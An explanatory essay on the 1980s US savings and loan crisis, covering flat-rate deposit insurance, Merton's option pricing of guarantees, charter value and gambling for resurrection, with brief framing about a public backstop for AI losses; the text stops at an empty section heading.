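# Flat-rate deposit insurance, the savings and loan crisis, and what they imply for a public backstop for AI losses

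## Savings and loan associations and their federal insurer

The savings and loan crisis was the insolvency of more than a thousand American mortgage lenders in the 1980s and the long public effort to repay their depositors. These lenders, called savings and loan associations or thrifts, took savings deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. The federal government insured the deposits, so when the thrifts could not repay them, taxpayers paid most of the bill. Their share was as much as $124 billion, according to Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis*. The crisis is relevant to whether a government should promise to cover extreme losses caused by AI, because the thrifts were also private firms taking risks with a public guarantee behind them.

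### How a thrift worked

The first thrift opened in Pennsylvania in 1831. Banks then did not lend for houses, so people who wanted one pooled their savings and lent the pool to a few members at a time. As those members repaid, others could borrow. By 1980 there were almost 4,000 thrifts with about $600 billion of assets. About $480 billion of that was in mortgages, which Robinson puts at half of the country's home-mortgage debt. Four in five thrifts were still mutuals, owned by their customers rather than by shareholders.

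A small invented thrift shows the arithmetic.

| What it owns | | What it owes, and what is left | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year mortgages at 8% | $100 million | Savings deposits at 5.5% | $95 million |
| | | Capital | $5 million |

Each year the mortgages bring in $8 million, the depositors receive about $5.2 million, and staff and buildings cost perhaps $1.5 million, leaving a profit of roughly $1.3 million. The last line of the table, capital (also called net worth), is what the assets are worth minus what the thrift owes. If the mortgages lose $3 million in value, capital falls to $2 million and the depositors are still safe. If they lose $7 million, the thrift owes $2 million more than it owns and is insolvent. Depositors rarely all ask for their money on the same day, and new deposits can pay the ones who leave, so an insolvent thrift could stay open for years.

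A thrift is vulnerable because it has promised the home buyer 8 percent for thirty years, while the depositor can leave tomorrow or demand a better rate for staying. This mismatch was smaller before the 1930s. According to Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, thrifts then raised money mainly by selling members shares that were supposedly hard to withdraw, and their mortgages ran about eleven years on average. In the 1930s, federal housing policy promoted fixed-rate loans of twenty or thirty years, and federal insurance guaranteed the face value of the shares, which in effect turned them into short-term deposits.

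### The insurer and the Bank Board

Governments insure deposits to stop runs. A bank or thrift lends out most of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay everyone at once even if all its loans are good. Depositors who suspect that others are about to withdraw do best to withdraw first, and if enough of them do, they can ruin a sound institution. Insured depositors have no reason to join a run because their savings are safe whatever happens. Between the start of 1929 and March 1933, 6,169 American banks suspended operations, and by 4 March 1933 all 48 states had declared bank holidays or otherwise restricted deposits. That June, Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to insure deposits at banks. At least 149 earlier proposals for federal deposit insurance had failed over 57 years, according to Christine Bradley's history of insurance coverage, written for the FDIC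 (2000).

The objection to insurance was just as old. At hearings in 1932, Representative John Cable warned that bankers with fully insured depositors would "make loans which their good judgment would tell them were unsafe". This is now called moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the loss. On the balance sheet above, a loss of $20 million would cost the thrift's owners $5 million and its insurer $15 million. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what the thrift is doing with their money. Partly for that reason, Congress limited coverage, initially to $2,500 per depositor.

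Thrifts got their own insurer in 1934, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). It was part of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress had created in 1932 to oversee twelve regional Home Loan Banks. Thrifts owned stock in these banks and borrowed from them at low rates. From 1933 the Bank Board could also charter and regulate thrifts. A single agency thus promoted the thrift industry, chartered its new federal members, regulated it and insured its deposits. Commercial banks had one agency to charter them and another, the FDIC, to insure them, a contrast that the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* draws throughout.

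The FSLIC charged each thrift a regular premium for insurance, set as a share of its deposits regardless of risk. The Bank Board's rules were meant to limit risk, and for decades they seemed to be enough. In the 45 years before 1980, only 143 thrifts failed, at a cost to the FSLIC of $306 million.

### Deposit-rate ceilings and the rise in interest rates

Interest rates began to climb in the mid-1960s, when the government paid for the Vietnam War without raising taxes to match. The higher rates squeezed thrifts, which asked Congress for help. Under Regulation Q, the Federal Reserve had capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits since the 1930s, and in 1966 Congress extended such caps to thrifts. The economist and former Bank Board member Lawrence White calls this remedy a "patch" in *The Savings and Loan Debacle*. With the caps in place, a thrift could pay savers less than the market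 rate without losing them to rival thrifts or banks, whose rates were also capped.

This worked only while savers had no better place to put their money. The first money market mutual funds, which pool small sums and invest them in short-term debt at market rates, appeared in 1972. They held $3.3 billion at the end of 1977 and $236.3 billion five years later. To slow the outflow of deposits, regulators let banks and thrifts offer a six-month certificate from June 1978, with a minimum deposit of $10,000 and a rate tied to Treasury bills. The certificates slowed the outflow, but many buyers moved money from low-interest passbook accounts, so the thrifts kept those deposits and paid far more interest on them.

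At least three study groups saw the danger in the 1970s and urged Congress to let thrifts offer adjustable-rate mortgages, make other kinds of loans and pay market rates for deposits. According to the FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis*, the proposals failed partly because housing groups and many members of Congress feared they would make mortgages more expensive. Thrifts also did not want to lose their right to pay depositors slightly more than banks did, and banks would accept wider powers for thrifts only if that right ended immediately. Federal regulators did not broadly authorize adjustable-rate mortgages until April 1981.

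In October 1979 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, moved to restrict the growth of the money supply to bring down inflation. Short-term interest rates rose from 9.06 percent in June 1979 to 15.2 percent in March 1980, according to Econlib's *Savings and Loan Crisis*, and the rate on new thirty-year mortgages peaked above 18 percent.

### What the rise did to one mortgage

Take a thrift that has lent $100,000 for thirty years at 8 percent. The borrower pays $733.76 a month, and that sum never changes. Now suppose mortgage rates rise to 12 percent. Anyone with $100,000 can make a new loan that brings in $1,028.61 a month, so nobody will pay $100,000 for the old one. It is worth only the price at which 360 payments of $733.76 yield 12 percent a year, or 1 percent a month:

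$733.76 × (1 − 1.01^−360) ÷ 0.01 ≈ $71,300

The borrower has not missed a payment, and the house may well have gained value. Many borrowers move and repay early, which softens the blow. If this one repays after ten years, the loan is worth about $77,700, close to the $80,000 that the FDIC uses in an illustration of its own. Either way the thrift still owes its depositors every dollar. It has $5 of capital for each $100 of loans and has lost more than $20. In fact, if all its loans were new thirty-year loans that ran to term, a rise from 8 to 8.6 percent would be enough to make it insolvent. (Real thrifts held loans of many ages, and the ones near repayment lose much less.)

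Thrifts' accounts did not show this. They carried a mortgage at its original value less repayments, regardless of its market value, so the loss appeared slowly, through income. If the average rate on the invented thrift's deposits rises from 5.5 to 10 percent, the thrift still earns $8 million a year but pays $9.5 million in interest and $1.5 million in running costs. It loses $3 million a year and uses up its capital in twenty months. These annual losses are the fall in the value of the mortgages, spread over time.

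### The 1980 law

Congress responded with the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act, which became law on 31 March 1980. It phased out the deposit-rate ceilings over six years and began to expand the kinds of loans thrifts could make. It also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, effective immediately.

How the provision on the insurance limit got into the bill was later disputed. A 1989 book on the crisis called it "almost an afterthought". Donald Regan, a former Treasury secretary, told Congress in 1990 that the conference session had taken place "in the dead of night", though he was repeating what others had told him. William Seidman, a former FDIC chairman, also described a late-night meeting of the conference committee, which reconciles House and Senate bills, without the normal review by press or public. The bill's formal title lends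 these accounts some support. As given in the U.S. Senate's *Conference Report* (1980), it mentions automatic transfers, interest-bearing checking accounts and remote service units, but includes the insurance limit only under "other purposes".

But the idea had been public since October 1979, when, according to Bradley's history for the FDIC, Senators William Proxmire and Jake Garn discussed a higher limit on the Senate floor. A bill to set it at $100,000 followed in December. At hearings in 1980 the Federal Reserve Board favored $100,000. The FDIC's chairman, Irving Sprague, calculated that $60,000 would make up for inflation since the last increase in 1974. He would accept $100,000 if Congress also reduced the premium refunds that insured banks received, and Congress cut them from two thirds to 60 percent of the FDIC's net premium income.

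The increase was meant to help thrifts attract deposits. Congress had also raised the insurance limit in 1966, 1969 and 1974, when thrifts were losing deposits, and believed that each increase had brought money back. Thrifts feared that they could not survive the end of the ceilings on deposit interest rates without a new way to attract savers. One supporter told the Senate that the increase would not add to the insurance fund's costs. That was roughly true on the day it took effect, but the fund had agreed to cover larger losses if thrifts failed. Benston and colleagues observe that the change moved risk, and the work of monitoring it, from depositors to the Bank Board and the FSLIC. The mortgages behind the deposits were losing value at the time.

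### The losses of 1980 to 1982

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts insured by the FSLIC | 3,993 | 3,751 | 3,287 |
| Net income | $0.8 billion | −$4.6 billion | −$4.1 billion |
| Tangible capital | $32 billion | $25 billion | $4 billion |
| Tangible capital as a share of assets | 5.3% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Insolvent thrifts still open | 43 | 112 | 415 |
| Their assets | $0.4 billion | $28.5 billion | $220 billion |

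These FDIC figures use tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and similar assets that could not be sold to pay depositors. Tangible capital fell by $28 billion in two years, while reported losses were only $8.7 billion. Mergers probably explain much of the difference. When a thrift took over an insolvent one, it wrote the acquired mortgages down to market value and recorded the shortfall as goodwill. Because tangible capital excludes goodwill, it then reflected losses that historical-cost accounting had hidden.

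Thrifts that did not merge kept their losses off their books. Benston and colleagues cite Andrew Carron's estimate that the industry's net worth at market values was minus $17.5 billion at the end of 1980, when the books showed $32 billion of tangible capital. They also cite Edward Kane's estimate of perhaps minus $109 billion at the end of 1982, with two thirds of thrifts insolvent. They think such figures may be too high, since thrift managers and the Bank Board expected interest rates to fall, and rates did drop sharply in the second half of 1982. But even a third of Kane's figure would have been more than five times the FSLIC's reserves.

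Very little of this was the result of reckless lending. In 1982 some 85 percent of thrifts lost money, which is easier to explain by a shock that hit them all than by the misconduct of a few. Mutual savings banks, most of them in the Northeast, also held long-term fixed-rate assets against savings deposits, but the FDIC insured them. They lost nearly $3.3 billion over the same three years, and at many of them the market value of assets fell 25 to 30 percent below what they owed. The FDIC found nothing wrong with the quality of their loans. Having a different insurer and supervisor did not change the outcome, because the savings banks had the same kind of balance sheet as the thrifts.

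Kane replies that insurance played a part even here, because depositors with their own money at stake would not have funded thirty-year loans with passbook accounts, or would have charged a great deal to do so. This argument is persuasive about how the mismatch could grow so large and last so long, but it is much weaker at explaining anyone's choices around 1980. By then, law, regulation and the tax code had long pushed thrifts toward fixed-rate mortgages, and most of the loans that lost value were already on their books. The moral hazard that mattered later, in which owners sought out bad bets because the insurer would pay, required thrifts that had little left to lose and were free to lend on something other than houses.

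Both conditions were in place by the end of 1982. That October, a second law, the Garn–St Germain Act, had further widened thrifts' lending powers. In three years, the FSLIC had dealt with 118 failures at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion, and regulators had also arranged 259 mergers. The FSLIC had $6.3 billion left, and 415 insolvent thrifts were still open.

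## The flat premium and why it rewarded risk

### What the FSLIC charged

The 415 insolvent thrifts still open at the end of 1982 paid the same insurance rate as the soundest thrifts in the country. The FSLIC charged one twelfth of 1 percent of deposits a year, or about 8 cents per $100. In 1985 it added a special charge of one eighth of 1 percent, raising the total to about 21 cents. The invented thrift with $95 million of deposits would have paid about $79,000 a year, and later about $198,000. It would have owed the same amount whether its money was in Treasury bills or in half-built shopping centers.

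The FDIC charged banks one twelfth of 1 percent too. Congress fixed that rate in 1935, according to the economic historian Eugene White's *The Legacy of Deposit Insurance* (1998). Several states had already tried insuring bank deposits, with mixed results at best, so members of Congress knew the dangers. But the flat rate made large banks subsidize small ones, which had lobbied for insurance. Banks paid it on all their deposits, while the insurance covered only the first $5,000 of each account. In 1936 the 10,014 banks with under $1 million of deposits had 85 percent of their deposits insured, and the 209 largest banks had 28 percent. White thinks this hidden redistribution is why deposit insurance outlasted most of the other New Deal banking rules.

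If a premium is too low overall, the insurer eventually runs out of money. But even a premium that covers the insurer's costs rewards risk if it doesn't rise when a thrift takes more risk. The special charge of 1985 addressed only the shortage of money. It multiplied every thrift's bill by two and a half, so careful thrifts helped pay for losses they had not caused.

### The guarantee as an option

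In *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977), the economist Robert Merton worked out what such a guarantee is worth by treating it as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a set date.

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 and the regulator will next audit it in a year. If the assets are then worth $120, the owners can pay the depositors and keep $20. If the assets are worth $90, the owners walk away, since they are not personally liable for the thrift's debts, and the insurer pays the missing $10. This leaves the owners where they would be if they had sold the assets to the insurer for $100 and used the money to pay the depositors. Insurance therefore gives them the right to sell the thrift's assets at a price equal to its deposits, and the premium is what they pay for that right.

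A right to sell at a fixed price is worth more when the value of the thing to be sold varies more. A thrift with $105 of assets and $100 of deposits leaves its owners a stake of $5. If they move everything into a project that is equally likely to be worth $125 or $85, the average value of the assets is still $105. But the owners will have either $25 or nothing, an average of $12.50, while the insurer will lose either nothing or $15, an average of $7.50. The owners' average gain of $7.50 equals the insurer's average loss. The insured depositors are indifferent, and under a flat premium the owners pay nothing extra for the added risk.

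Merton's formula gives the fair price of the guarantee, g, per dollar of deposits:

g = N(h2) − N(h1) ÷ d

h1 = (ln d − s²T/2) ÷ (s√T)

h2 = h1 + s√T

Here d is the present value of the deposits divided by the value of the assets, T is the years to the next audit, and s is the volatility of the assets, the standard deviation of their yearly percentage change in value. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal (bell curve) variable falls below x. N(h2) is the probability that the assets will fall short of the deposits, calculated as if assets grew on average at the riskless interest rate. The other term subtracts the value of the assets that the insurer takes over in those cases.

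For the thrift with $105 of assets and $100 of deposits, d is 0.952 and its logarithm is −0.0488. With a volatility of 5 percent and an audit in one year, h1 comes to −1.001 and h2 to −0.951. Then N(h2) is 0.1709, N(h1) is 0.1585, and g is 0.1709 − 0.1585 ÷ 0.952, or about 0.0045. A fair insurer would charge 0.45 percent of deposits. The same steps give the fair price for other thrifts, each with $100 of deposits:

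| Volatility of assets | Capital of $1 | Capital of $5 | Capital of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 1.54% | 0.45% | 0.06% |
| 15% | 5.52% | 3.95% | 2.50% |

The actual premium was 0.083 percent in every cell. That is the fair price for a thrift with $5 of capital and a volatility of a little over 3 percent. At 2 percent volatility, the same thrift pays about seventeen times the fair price, and at 15 percent it pays about one forty-seventh of the fair price. Capital matters as much as volatility. If a thrift's capital falls from $10 to $1 while its volatility stays at 5 percent, the fair price rises from 0.06 to 1.54 percent, even though the thrift has not chosen to take more risk. Rising interest rates eroded capital in this way at most thrifts between 1980 and 1982.

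### How far the price was from fair

*Bank Risk and Deposit Insurance* (Laeven 2002) sets out the formula's simplifying assumptions. The formula assumes that deposits are the firm's only debt, that insurance covers all of them with interest, and that asset values move without sudden jumps. It also assumes that the insurer settles accounts at the next audit. If a regulator instead leaves an insolvent thrift open, the owners keep their option for longer, and the formula underestimates the option's value.

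The assumption about jumps also makes the price too low. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, noted that bond prices make large sudden moves much more often than a bell curve would predict. McCulloch fitted a distribution with fatter tails to month-end prices of Treasury securities up to 1977, relying mainly on the last ten years of that period. For a bank with 10 percent capital and a portfolio of long-term government bonds, the fair premium was 1.17 percent under McCulloch's approach, compared with roughly 0.06 percent under Merton's.

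McCulloch also estimated the fair insurance premium for a typical thrift, with capital of 7 percent of assets and a portfolio of twenty-year mortgages. It came to 1.10 percent of the thrift's liabilities, about thirteen times the one twelfth of 1 percent that banks were paying the FDIC. That premium would cover only interest-rate risk, not losses from bad loans or dishonest managers. Measured at market prices, such a thrift would become insolvent about once every eight and a half years. The estimate is rough because borrowers often repay early, which makes the mortgages shorter and safer, and because the average thrift had less capital, about 6 percent, which made it riskier.

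McCulloch's paper also explains why a premium this low could look adequate for decades. A car insurer pays for some crashes every year, so its income and claims roughly balance. A rise in interest rates hurts all lenders with long-term loans at the same time. In most years, McCulloch wrote, no banks would fail from this cause, but once every ten or a hundred years all of them would be in trouble. The FDIC should therefore have kept its premiums through the quiet years, but it was returning about half of them to the banks.

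A fair premium would have been hard to collect. At 1.10 percent, the hypothetical thrift would have owed about $1 million a year of its $1.3 million profit. McCulloch expected a thrift facing such a charge to change its assets quickly, which in practice meant holding fewer long-term fixed-rate mortgages. But the federal government had encouraged those mortgages for forty years, so the flat premium also subsidized home loans.

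### Who came in

Moral hazard is about how the insured behave, while adverse selection is about who signs up. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, coverage is a bargain for the riskiest customers and poor value for the safest, so the insurer ends up with too many risky customers. In the thrift industry, selection worked mainly through ownership. Federal insurance already covered nearly all thrifts, so few were choosing whether to have it, but a person with a risky plan could acquire a thrift.

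Until 1982, the Bank Board required a federally chartered thrift with shareholders to have at least 400 of them. No individual could hold more than 10 percent of the shares and no controlling group more than 25 percent, and three quarters of the shareholders had to live or do business in the thrift's market. The Bank Board dropped these limits in April 1982. Buyers could also pay with land or other real estate instead of cash. The Board wanted to bring new capital into an industry that had lost most of its own.

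The buyer needed little capital. In January 1982 the Bank Board had lowered the minimum to 3 percent of insured deposits, and a new thrift had twenty years to build up to it, so it needed only 0.15 percent in the first year. According to the FDIC's history of the crisis, a founder who put in the required $2 million could hold about $1.3 billion of assets by the end of that year. A fall of less than one sixth of 1 percent in the value of those assets would make the thrift insolvent. Under Merton's formula, with a volatility of 5 percent, the guarantee on its deposits was worth about $25 million for the following year, compared with a flat premium of $1.1 million.

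Between 1980 and 1986 federal and state authorities chartered 492 new thrifts with FSLIC insurance, 221 of them in 1984 and 1985. Earlier regulators had granted a charter only if the community needed another thrift. Under the Reagan administration, the Bank Board approved any applicant with competent managers and a sound business plan. The newcomers included dentists who had never run a financial institution and real estate developers who could lend to their own projects. Others bought existing thrifts, many of which had converted from customer ownership to shareholder ownership. Thrifts with shareholders rose from 21 percent of the industry in 1981 to 38 percent in 1986, when they held 64 percent of its assets.

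This shift in ownership matters because Merton's argument depends on owners collecting the profits from risk-taking. A mutual thrift had no shareholders, and its managers could hardly pay themselves a share of the profit from a successful gamble. While most thrifts were mutuals, few people were in a good position to profit from the option that deposit insurance created.

The price of insurance may not have been what drew people in. Texas, Florida and California were growing quickly, so a new lender there could have good prospects. State laws in all three allowed thrifts to invest in almost anything, which would have attracted developers even if the premium had been fair. It is also hard to separate selection from moral hazard in the records, because a developer who buys a thrift to gamble and an existing manager who turns to gambling leave similar loan books. One piece of evidence points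 toward moral hazard. According to the Chicago Fed's *What We Know About the Deposit Insurance Problem* (1990), most of the weak thrifts that moved heavily into new kinds of business after 1982 were already insolvent when they started.

### Why so few thrifts failed before 1980

The flat premium cannot by itself explain why thrift losses suddenly appeared around 1980. The premium had hardly changed since the 1930s, so if it rewarded risk, it should have done so all along, yet thrift failures were rare and cheap until 1980.

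For thrifts, part of the answer is that the rules kept them in home mortgages, where defaults cost little because house prices usually rose. In the formula, regulators and a calm economy kept s low, and the owners could not raise it much.

The economist Michael Keeley offered a different explanation, which applies to banks as well, in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). A bank that is closed loses its charter, and with it the right to make future profits. The value of those profits, called charter value, does not appear on the balance sheet, and the insurer does not compensate the owner for losing it. An owner with a valuable charter therefore has a reason to be careful whatever the premium.

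In the bet described earlier, the owners start with a stake of $5, and betting raises its average value to $12.50. If the thrift also has a charter worth $20 to them, staying safe gives them $25, while betting gives them $45 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $22.50. With a charter worth only $10, staying safe gives them $15 and betting gives them an average of $17.50. The two choices are worth the same when the charter is worth $15, the amount by which the assets would fall short if the bet failed. Park and Peristiani give the general rule in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators or a Potential Source of Market Discipline?* Leaving aside the charter's value to a thrift that never fails, the owners' gain from taking risk is the probability of failure times the difference between the shortfall and the charter value.

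Charters were valuable because regulation limited competition. Chartering agencies restricted the number of new banks and thrifts, state laws restricted branches, and the deposit-rate ceilings reduced competition for savers. McCulloch noted that after the bad years of 1966 and 1969, the ceilings gave thrifts monopoly-like profits that gradually restored their capital. Money market funds, the end of the ceilings and the new charters then took those profits away. In Keeley's account, a flat premium was tolerable while owners had valuable charters to lose, and became dangerous as competition reduced the charters' value.

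Keeley tested this on the sample described in the 1988 working paper of the same title, which has yearly data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks). Keeley measured charter value as the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value, the value in its accounts, since investors will pay more than book value for a firm they expect to earn unusually high profits. The ratio fell sharply in the 1970s. Consistent with the theory, companies with higher ratios held more capital at market values and paid less interest on large certificates of deposit, which were mostly uninsured, so their interest rates reflected risk.

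*Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) explains a flaw in this measure. A firm's market value includes the value of its deposit guarantee, so a reckless bank may have a high ratio because its put option is valuable, even if its charter is worth little. Studies that use bad loans, a common measure of risk, have a different problem. Bad loans directly reduce a bank's share price, so these studies will find that risky banks have low ratios, whatever their owners intended. Some later studies confirmed Keeley's result, others found that it depended on the years chosen, and Gary Gorton and Richard Rosen found in 1995 that the choices of well-capitalized banks did not fit the theory.

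Timing is also a problem for the charter-value explanation. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, competition had already begun to erode charters in the 1960s, and Keeley's ratio had partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Yet thrift failures kept rising, from 26 in 1984 to 65 in 1986 and 190 in 1988. A defender can answer that the failures came years after the decisions that caused them, and that large banks recovered while thrifts did not. But if the two groups diverged, we can learn little about thrifts from the data on large banks.

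Gan's own test uses thrifts in Texas, where some of the most permissive thrift laws in the country let owners take nearly as much risk as they wanted. In 1986 the price of oil collapsed, and a new tax law made real estate less attractive to investors. Office buildings in the Southwest lost about 30 percent of their value between 1985 and 1987, and the average Texas thrift stopped making a profit. Theory predicts that after such a shock, thrifts with good prospects will become more careful in order to survive, while those with poor prospects will take all the risk they can.

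Gan measured each thrift's prospects by its profits in 1984, before the shock, and related them to the number of competitors in its town. Gan measured risk by the share of assets in direct real estate investments and by reliance on brokered deposits, large sums that brokers gather from savers around the country for whichever institution pays most. Thrifts in towns with more competitors earned less. After the shock, thrifts with lower charter value were more likely to increase their risk, and the link between low charter value and high risk became stronger. In urban areas, where thrifts faced more rivals, direct real estate investment rose on average from 1.0 to 2.7 percent of assets between 1984 and 1987, and brokered deposits rose from 4.4 to 8.7 percent. Direct investment did not rise in rural areas.

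This is the best evidence that charter value mattered to thrifts, because they could not have caused the change in the oil price. Its first step is weak, though. The number of competitors, past profits and the other variables together explain only about 5 percent of the differences in thrift profits in 1984, and one year's profit is a poor guide to all the profits an owner expects. Still, Gan found an effect, even though a noisy measure usually makes a real effect harder to find.

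Park and Peristiani estimated how many bank holding companies had owners with more to gain than to lose from risk between 1986 and 1992. They used records of actual failures to estimate each company's chance of failing within a year, then compared that chance with the company's market value relative to book value. Up to a failure probability of about 17 percent a year, riskier companies were worth less to their shareholders. Above that point, riskier companies were worth more, as expected if the option is worth more than the charter. Only about 3 percent of the companies were above it.

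All of these companies had insurance at the same flat price until 1993, and nearly all of their shareholders still lost by taking more risk. This is strong evidence that a flat premium does not lead an ordinary, solvent bank to gamble. Thrifts were in a much worse position. At the end of 1985, 705 of the 3,246 thrifts insured by the FSLIC, more than one in five, were insolvent when goodwill was excluded from their assets. The FSLIC's premium had never varied with risk, and by then a large part of the industry had owners who could profit from taking more of it.

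### Charging for risk

The obvious remedy is to make the premium rise with risk, as Thomas Mayer had proposed in 1965. In 1978 William Sharpe suggested instead keeping one premium and making each bank hold enough capital for that premium to be fair. McCulloch regarded the two proposals as the same idea, and the calculations show how demanding either would have been. A bank that held only one-year bonds would have needed 14 percent capital to justify a premium of one twelfth of 1 percent. Even with 15 percent capital, a thrift with twenty-year mortgages would have paid only about a seventh of the fair premium.

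Congress abolished the FSLIC in 1989 and made the FDIC the insurer of thrifts. Two years later it required the FDIC to base premiums on risk. From January 1993 the FDIC sorted banks and thrifts into nine groups, based on three levels of capital and three levels of examiners' ratings. The safest group paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31. Premiums differed by only 8 cents, while in Merton's table the fair price for thrifts with the same capital runs from half a cent to almost $4.

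Within a few years most banks were paying nothing. The bank insurance fund reached its legal target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits, and in 1996 Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-run, well-capitalized banks while the fund stayed at that level. From 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks qualified, so their premium was flat again, at zero. A bank that opened in those years could insure its deposits without ever having paid. The FDIC also entered the next crisis without a decade of premiums from these banks. At the end of 2009 its fund was $20.9 billion in deficit, and the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

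By then Congress had ended the exemption, and nearly all banks have paid since 2007. Since 2011 the FDIC has based the charge on a bank's total assets minus its tangible capital, rather than on its deposits, so that a bank cannot cut its bill by replacing deposits with other borrowing. The rate depends on examiners' ratings and on financial ratios that help predict failure, and the largest banks have a separate scorecard. In 2023 rates ran from 2.5 to 42 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to Acker and Jacewitz's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*. The riskiest banks therefore paid a rate about seventeen times that of the safest. This is a real incentive to limit risk, but rates rise much less steeply with risk than in Merton's table. The highest rate is roughly the fair price for a thrift with $5 of capital and a volatility of 5 percent.

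Part of the reason for the gap is practical. *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles* finds that fair premiums would be low for most banks and far higher for a small minority, which are the least able to pay. If the insurer reset premiums every year, they would also jump in a recession, when banks are weakest. A longer contract would smooth premiums, but the insurer would have to charge more on average because it would be promising to cover the bad years too.

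Measuring risk is harder still. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, approve of risk-based premiums in principle but think that errors in measuring capital and risk greatly weaken the American version. The method that researchers use relies on the stock market. A bank's share price and the size of its daily movements are both observable, and Merton's approach links them to the two things that are not, the true value of the bank's assets and their volatility. Laeven applied this to 144 listed banks in 14 economies and found that the resulting fair premiums helped to predict which banks would get into trouble. But most thrifts in 1980 were mutuals, with no shares for anyone to trade. (An insurer of extreme losses from AI would have a related problem, since such losses have no history from which to estimate s.)

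Yuk-Shee Chan, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor argued in 1992 that pricing deposit insurance by risk has a more basic problem than poor data. Suppose the insurer has to rely partly on what each bank reveals about itself. At a fair price, a risky bank that reports honestly pays exactly what its guarantee is worth and gains nothing from being insured. If it can pass as safe, it pays the low price and keeps the difference. With $5 of capital and a volatility of 15 percent, a thrift that passes for one with a volatility of 2 percent saves almost $4 a year on every $100 of deposits. The insurer cannot pay the bank to be honest without making the price unfair. As Laeven summarizes it, no scheme can both charge by risk and give banks a reason to tell the truth unless banks earn extra profits, either from a subsidy or limits on entry.

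Those extra profits are the charter value described earlier. If Chan and colleagues are right, the competition that eroded charters in the 1970s and 1980s also made a fair premium harder to achieve, and a government that wants both open competition and accurate prices may have to accept approximate ones. Their result is about perfect pricing, though, and an insurer can still improve its prices a good deal without reaching that standard. Bank examiners have information beyond what banks tell them. Any thrift could also have reported how long its mortgages had to run, and a premium based on that alone would have matched risk much more closely than the FSLIC's did.

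A higher premium is of little use once a thrift is insolvent. If its assets are worth $95 and it owes depositors $100, the formula at a volatility of 5 percent gives a fair premium of about 5.4 percent a year, nearly as much as the invented thrift paid its depositors in interest. No such thrift could have paid that, and trying to collect it would only have deepened the loss. Unlike a car insurer, the FSLIC could shut down a customer before the losses grew, but at the end of 1982 it had too little money to do so for most of the 415.

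## Gambling for resurrection and looting

The owners of an insolvent thrift had already lost their investment. Further losses would fall on the FSLIC, but the owners would keep the gains if the thrift recovered. This gave them a reason to take bets that were bad on average, a strategy economists call gambling for resurrection. Some owners instead took out more money than the thrift was worth and left its debts to the FSLIC, a practice Akerlof and Romer (1993) call looting.

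### A bet that only an insolvent owner would take

Suppose a thrift has assets of $90 and deposits of $100. It can hold safe assets until a regulator closes it, or put everything into a project that will be worth $125 with probability 0.2 and $65 with probability 0.8.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | $90 | $0 | $10 |
| Bet and win (one chance in five) | $125 | $25 | $0 |
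| Bet and lose (four chances in five) | $65 | $0 | $35 |
| Bet, on average | $77 | $5 | $28 |

The project turns $90 into $77 on average, so nobody would put their own money into it. The owners still prefer it because it gives them $5 on average, and they would otherwise get nothing. Their $5 costs the insurer an extra $18, and the other $13 is lost. The bet in the previous section, which a solvent thrift might take, moved money from the insurer to the owners without losing any.

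Enough capital makes such a bet unattractive. If a thrift with $10 of capital is offered the same gamble, a gain of $35 or a loss of $25, its owners keep $10 by playing safe and average $9 by betting, so they decline. With $5 of capital they would average $8 by betting, so they accept. The two choices are worth the same when the thrift has $8.75 of capital. A thrift can therefore have a reason to gamble before it is insolvent. At the end of 1982 the average thrift had 50 cents of tangible capital per $100 of assets. A valuable charter makes a solvent owner more careful, but an owner who expects to lose the charter may gamble to save it.

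An insolvent thrift also has a reason to grow. The one in the example needs its assets to gain 11 percent to become solvent again. If it takes in another $100 of deposits, it has $190 of assets against $200 of debts, and a gain of a little over 5 percent is enough. New deposits also provide the cash to pay interest on the old ones, which is why Edward Kane compared such thrifts to Ponzi schemes.

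### Why depositors kept lending

Lenders to an ordinary company in this condition would demand a much higher interest rate or ask for their money back. Brewer and Mondschean, in *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*, explain that creditors' concern for their money normally restrains shareholders who want to gamble. Insurance removed that restraint. The $100,000 limit did little to restore it, because savers could divide larger sums among several thrifts, and brokers made this easy. Regulators often protected larger deposits too. Shoven, Smart and Waldfogel (1991), in *Real Interest Rates and the Savings and Loan Crisis*, note that few failed thrifts closed for even an hour. A *Money* magazine article, "Savings: Everything is Bigger in Texas Except the Risk", presented savings in Texas as no riskier than elsewhere.

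A thrift could therefore raise more money by paying depositors a higher rate. Merrill Lynch reportedly sold $800 million of certificates of deposit for American Savings and Loan, a troubled thrift in California. Certificates of deposit, or CDs, are deposits that pay a set rate for a set term. In 1990 Richard Breeden, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that deposit insurance, rather than any belief among investors that the businesses were well run, had made money available to thrifts growing by 2,000 or 3,000 percent.

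### The growth of 1982 to 1985

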